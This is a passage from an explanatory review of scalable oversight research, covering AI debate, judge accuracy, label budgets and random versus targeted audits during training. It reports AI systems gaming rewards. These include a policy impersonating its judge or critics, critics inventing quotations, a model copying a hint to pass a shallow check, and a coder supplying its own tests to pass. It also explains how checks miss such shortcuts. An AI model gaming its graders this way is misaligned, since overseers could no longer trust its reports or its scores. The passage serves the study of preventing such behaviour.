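When every available argument for a true answer is fragile, the method rejects the answer. As with the distrustful rater in the first section, training would probably favour answers with many independent pieces of support over equally correct answers that depend on a fragile chain of reasoning. The method lets raters check more answers, but still not all of them.

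These results are theoretical, and the papers do not train a language model with either method. Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected an error in their main theorem in a later version. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proves that its protocol is the best possible for problems of this kind if it can use human judgments only by asking for them.

### People and models as judges

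Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with 507 people in total. Participants chose between two statements about a little-known technology, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single model argued for an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

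The improvement is real but limited, since people were still wrong 42% of the time afterwards. They started below the 50% expected from guessing because the questions were designed so that about half of the participants would begin with a false general belief. Results were mixed when weaker models were the judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but seemed to lower Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%.

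Debaters can also exploit people's biases. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), people judged more accurately when they relied on physical evidence, but nothing they based their reasoning on protected them from arguments that exploited their biases. Both experiments measured only the judges.

### Training a policy by debate

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a policy, a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, to solve competition mathematics problems. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model takes the place of human raters. Here a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged the solutions without an answer key. In debate training, the policy also played a critic that attacked the solution before the judge voted. If a share r of the judge's votes went to the solution, the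 solver received a reward of r and the critic received 1 − r.

Without a critic, the policy soon learned to fool the judge, and its reward rose while its accuracy fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or a critic. With debate, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and the policy kept most of its gains.

| Training | Highest accuracy on new problems |
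|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with debate | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the accuracy lost by not having an answer key. But part of its stability may come from gentler training, because the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate and used only half of each batch to train the model to solve problems.

The experiment also shows how easily a critic can mislead a judge. In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long text. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain subtle errors. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic often invented quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply helped that judge, though the solver also resorted to capital letters and accusations.

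In preliminary runs, critics that stayed fixed during training worked no better than having no critic. Elasky and colleagues found that critics improved verdicts, but they tested them on answers from models that hadn't trained against those critics. Such critics may stop helping once the policy learns what they miss.

### Many cheap labels or a few careful ones

Developers can also buy fewer but more careful judgments. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) priced correct labels at $1 each and unreliable labels, which came from a small language model, at 10 cents each. They trained an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 to answer yes-or-no questions, first on the unreliable labels and then on the correct ones, and looked for the best mixture at each budget. The last column below follows from the prices and the rounded shares of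 labels.

| Budget | Best accuracy | Cheap share of labels | Cheap share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% | about 47% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% | about 4% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% | 0% |

With very little money, it was best to buy only cheap labels, since a handful of careful ones weren't enough to train the model to do the task. With a large budget, it was best to buy only careful labels. In between, it was best to buy both, using cheap labels to train the model to do the task roughly and careful ones to refine its performance.

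The result may overstate how well cheap labels would work when raters favour outputs that are easy to check, since buying more labels from hurried raters doesn't remove a shortcut they share. Mallen and Belrose also tried buying careful labels for the examples where the model was least certain, which raised accuracy from 77% to 79% at the $257 budget. Choosing examples this way might miss a shortcut that the model had learned to approve with confidence. The experiment trained classifiers, which resemble reward models, but didn't use them to train a policy.

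Careful labels may need expertise as well as time. The contractors who competed with CriticGPT had a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent 50 minutes on a review. They still missed many bugs, partly because they didn't know the software libraries involved. At the $100 an hour that OpenAI paid experts for writing answers, a 50-minute review would cost about $83. Few developers could afford that for every comparison, which is a reason to check only some answers thoroughly.

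### Checking one answer in ten

Suppose a shortcut gains 1 point when nobody checks it and loses 9 points when a thorough check catches it. If raters check a random share p of answers, the shortcut gains on average

(1 − p) × 1 − p × 9 = 1 − 10p

The shortcut gains nothing at p = 10% and loses points above that. If a quick check takes 5 minutes and a thorough one takes another 50, checking a tenth of the answers thoroughly raises the average from 5 minutes to 10. Unlike a critique or a debate, a thorough check examines the quality itself, and the chance of one discourages the shortcut even in answers that don't get one.

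The example assumes that the thorough check always catches the shortcut. If it catches the shortcut only half the time, raters have to check more than 20% of answers. If it never catches the shortcut, no amount of checking helps, and the policy will move toward whatever the thorough check misses.

It also assumes that the penalty reaches the policy. In RLHF, the penalty can do so only through the reward model, whose input doesn't include whether anyone checked an answer. The reward model can learn to score the shortcut lower only if something in the text distinguishes it from honest work. If honest answers look the same, they get lower scores too, and training may eliminate that whole style of answer.

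The size of the penalty can also get lost when raters compare two answers. A shortcut that is caught loses the comparison, but the rater can't record that it should lose nine points. Suppose a shortcut has a 1-point lead when unchecked, which wins 73% of comparisons under the Bradley-Terry formula, and always loses when caught. If raters check 10% of comparisons, it still wins 66% overall. They would have to check about 32% to bring its win rate down to 50%.

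### Deep checks during training

Two recent studies trained policies with checks of this kind, using programs as both the quick and the thorough raters. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) covers reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, such as passed tests. It first proves that the quick check's records can't show which approved answers are wrong. The records would look the same if every approved answer were right, so some information about correctness has to come from elsewhere.

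They then trained a small language model to replace the digits in a sequence according to rules. The quick check looked only at the last two digits, and the prompt contained a hint with those two right and the others wrong, so the model could pass by copying the hint. After ordinary training, 99.4% of answers passed but only 2.2% were correct. The researchers added thorough checks on a random quarter of the passing answers. They used the errors to train the model away from similar answers, removing any part of the update that would lower the overall pass rate. The share of correct answers reached 95.2%, close to the 97.2% achieved by thoroughly checking every passing answer. The task was artificial, and its one shortcut was easy to recognize.

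Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had less success with random checks in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*. A four-billion-parameter model solved programming problems and could cheat by supplying its own tests. When the experiment began, it was already cheating in about a quarter of its answers. A passing answer scored 3.5, a failing one 0.5 and a caught cheat usually −2.5.

| Passing answers checked | Score for a caught cheat | Cheating at the end |
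|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 53% |
| A random third | −2.5 | 46–56% |
| A third, chosen by question | −2.5 | near zero |
| A fifth, chosen by question | −2.5 | under 1% |
| A tenth, chosen by question | −2.5 | 40–45% |
| All | 0.5 | 1–21% |
| All | −2.5 | near zero |

In the 10% example, checking a random third of the passing answers wasn't enough because a cheat, compared with an honest failure, gained 3 points when unchecked and lost 3 when caught. Random checks would have had to cover more than half of the passing answers. The result for a score of 0.5 shows that treating a caught cheat as an ordinary failure can be too weak a penalty even when the checks miss nothing.

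Targeting particular questions worked much better. The training method compares several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. It therefore gives the strongest reinforcement to a cheat that passes when nearly all the other answers fail, so Li and colleagues thoroughly checked every passing answer to the questions with the fewest passes. Over the whole run, this took about half as many thorough checks as random selection, because cheating soon died out and left fewer passing answers to check.

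Random checks can also work if the penalty is large enough. In a second task, writing arithmetic expressions, the researchers checked 28% of passing answers and lowered the score for a caught cheat from −0.8 to −5.94, so that cheating earned the same average score as if they had checked every passing answer. Cheating fell below 1%, as expected from the example, but the model's solve rate on new problems was 6 to 12 percentage points lower than that of a model trained with chosen checks. Li and colleagues attribute the lower rate to the noise that rare, large penalties add to training.

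Even a large penalty may not have its full effect. Many versions of this training method divide the scores for each question by their spread, and a single large penalty increases that spread. When the researchers included this step, 19% of answers still involved cheating at the end.

Both studies used small models and assumed that their thorough checks made no mistakes. Both also used the result of each check to train the policy directly, without a reward model. Li and colleagues could have run their checks on every answer, but limited the number by design. The studies support the idea that occasional deep checks can remove a shortcut, but they don't test whether deep checks by people would do so in RLHF, where a reward model has to learn to recognize the shortcut from a few caught cases.
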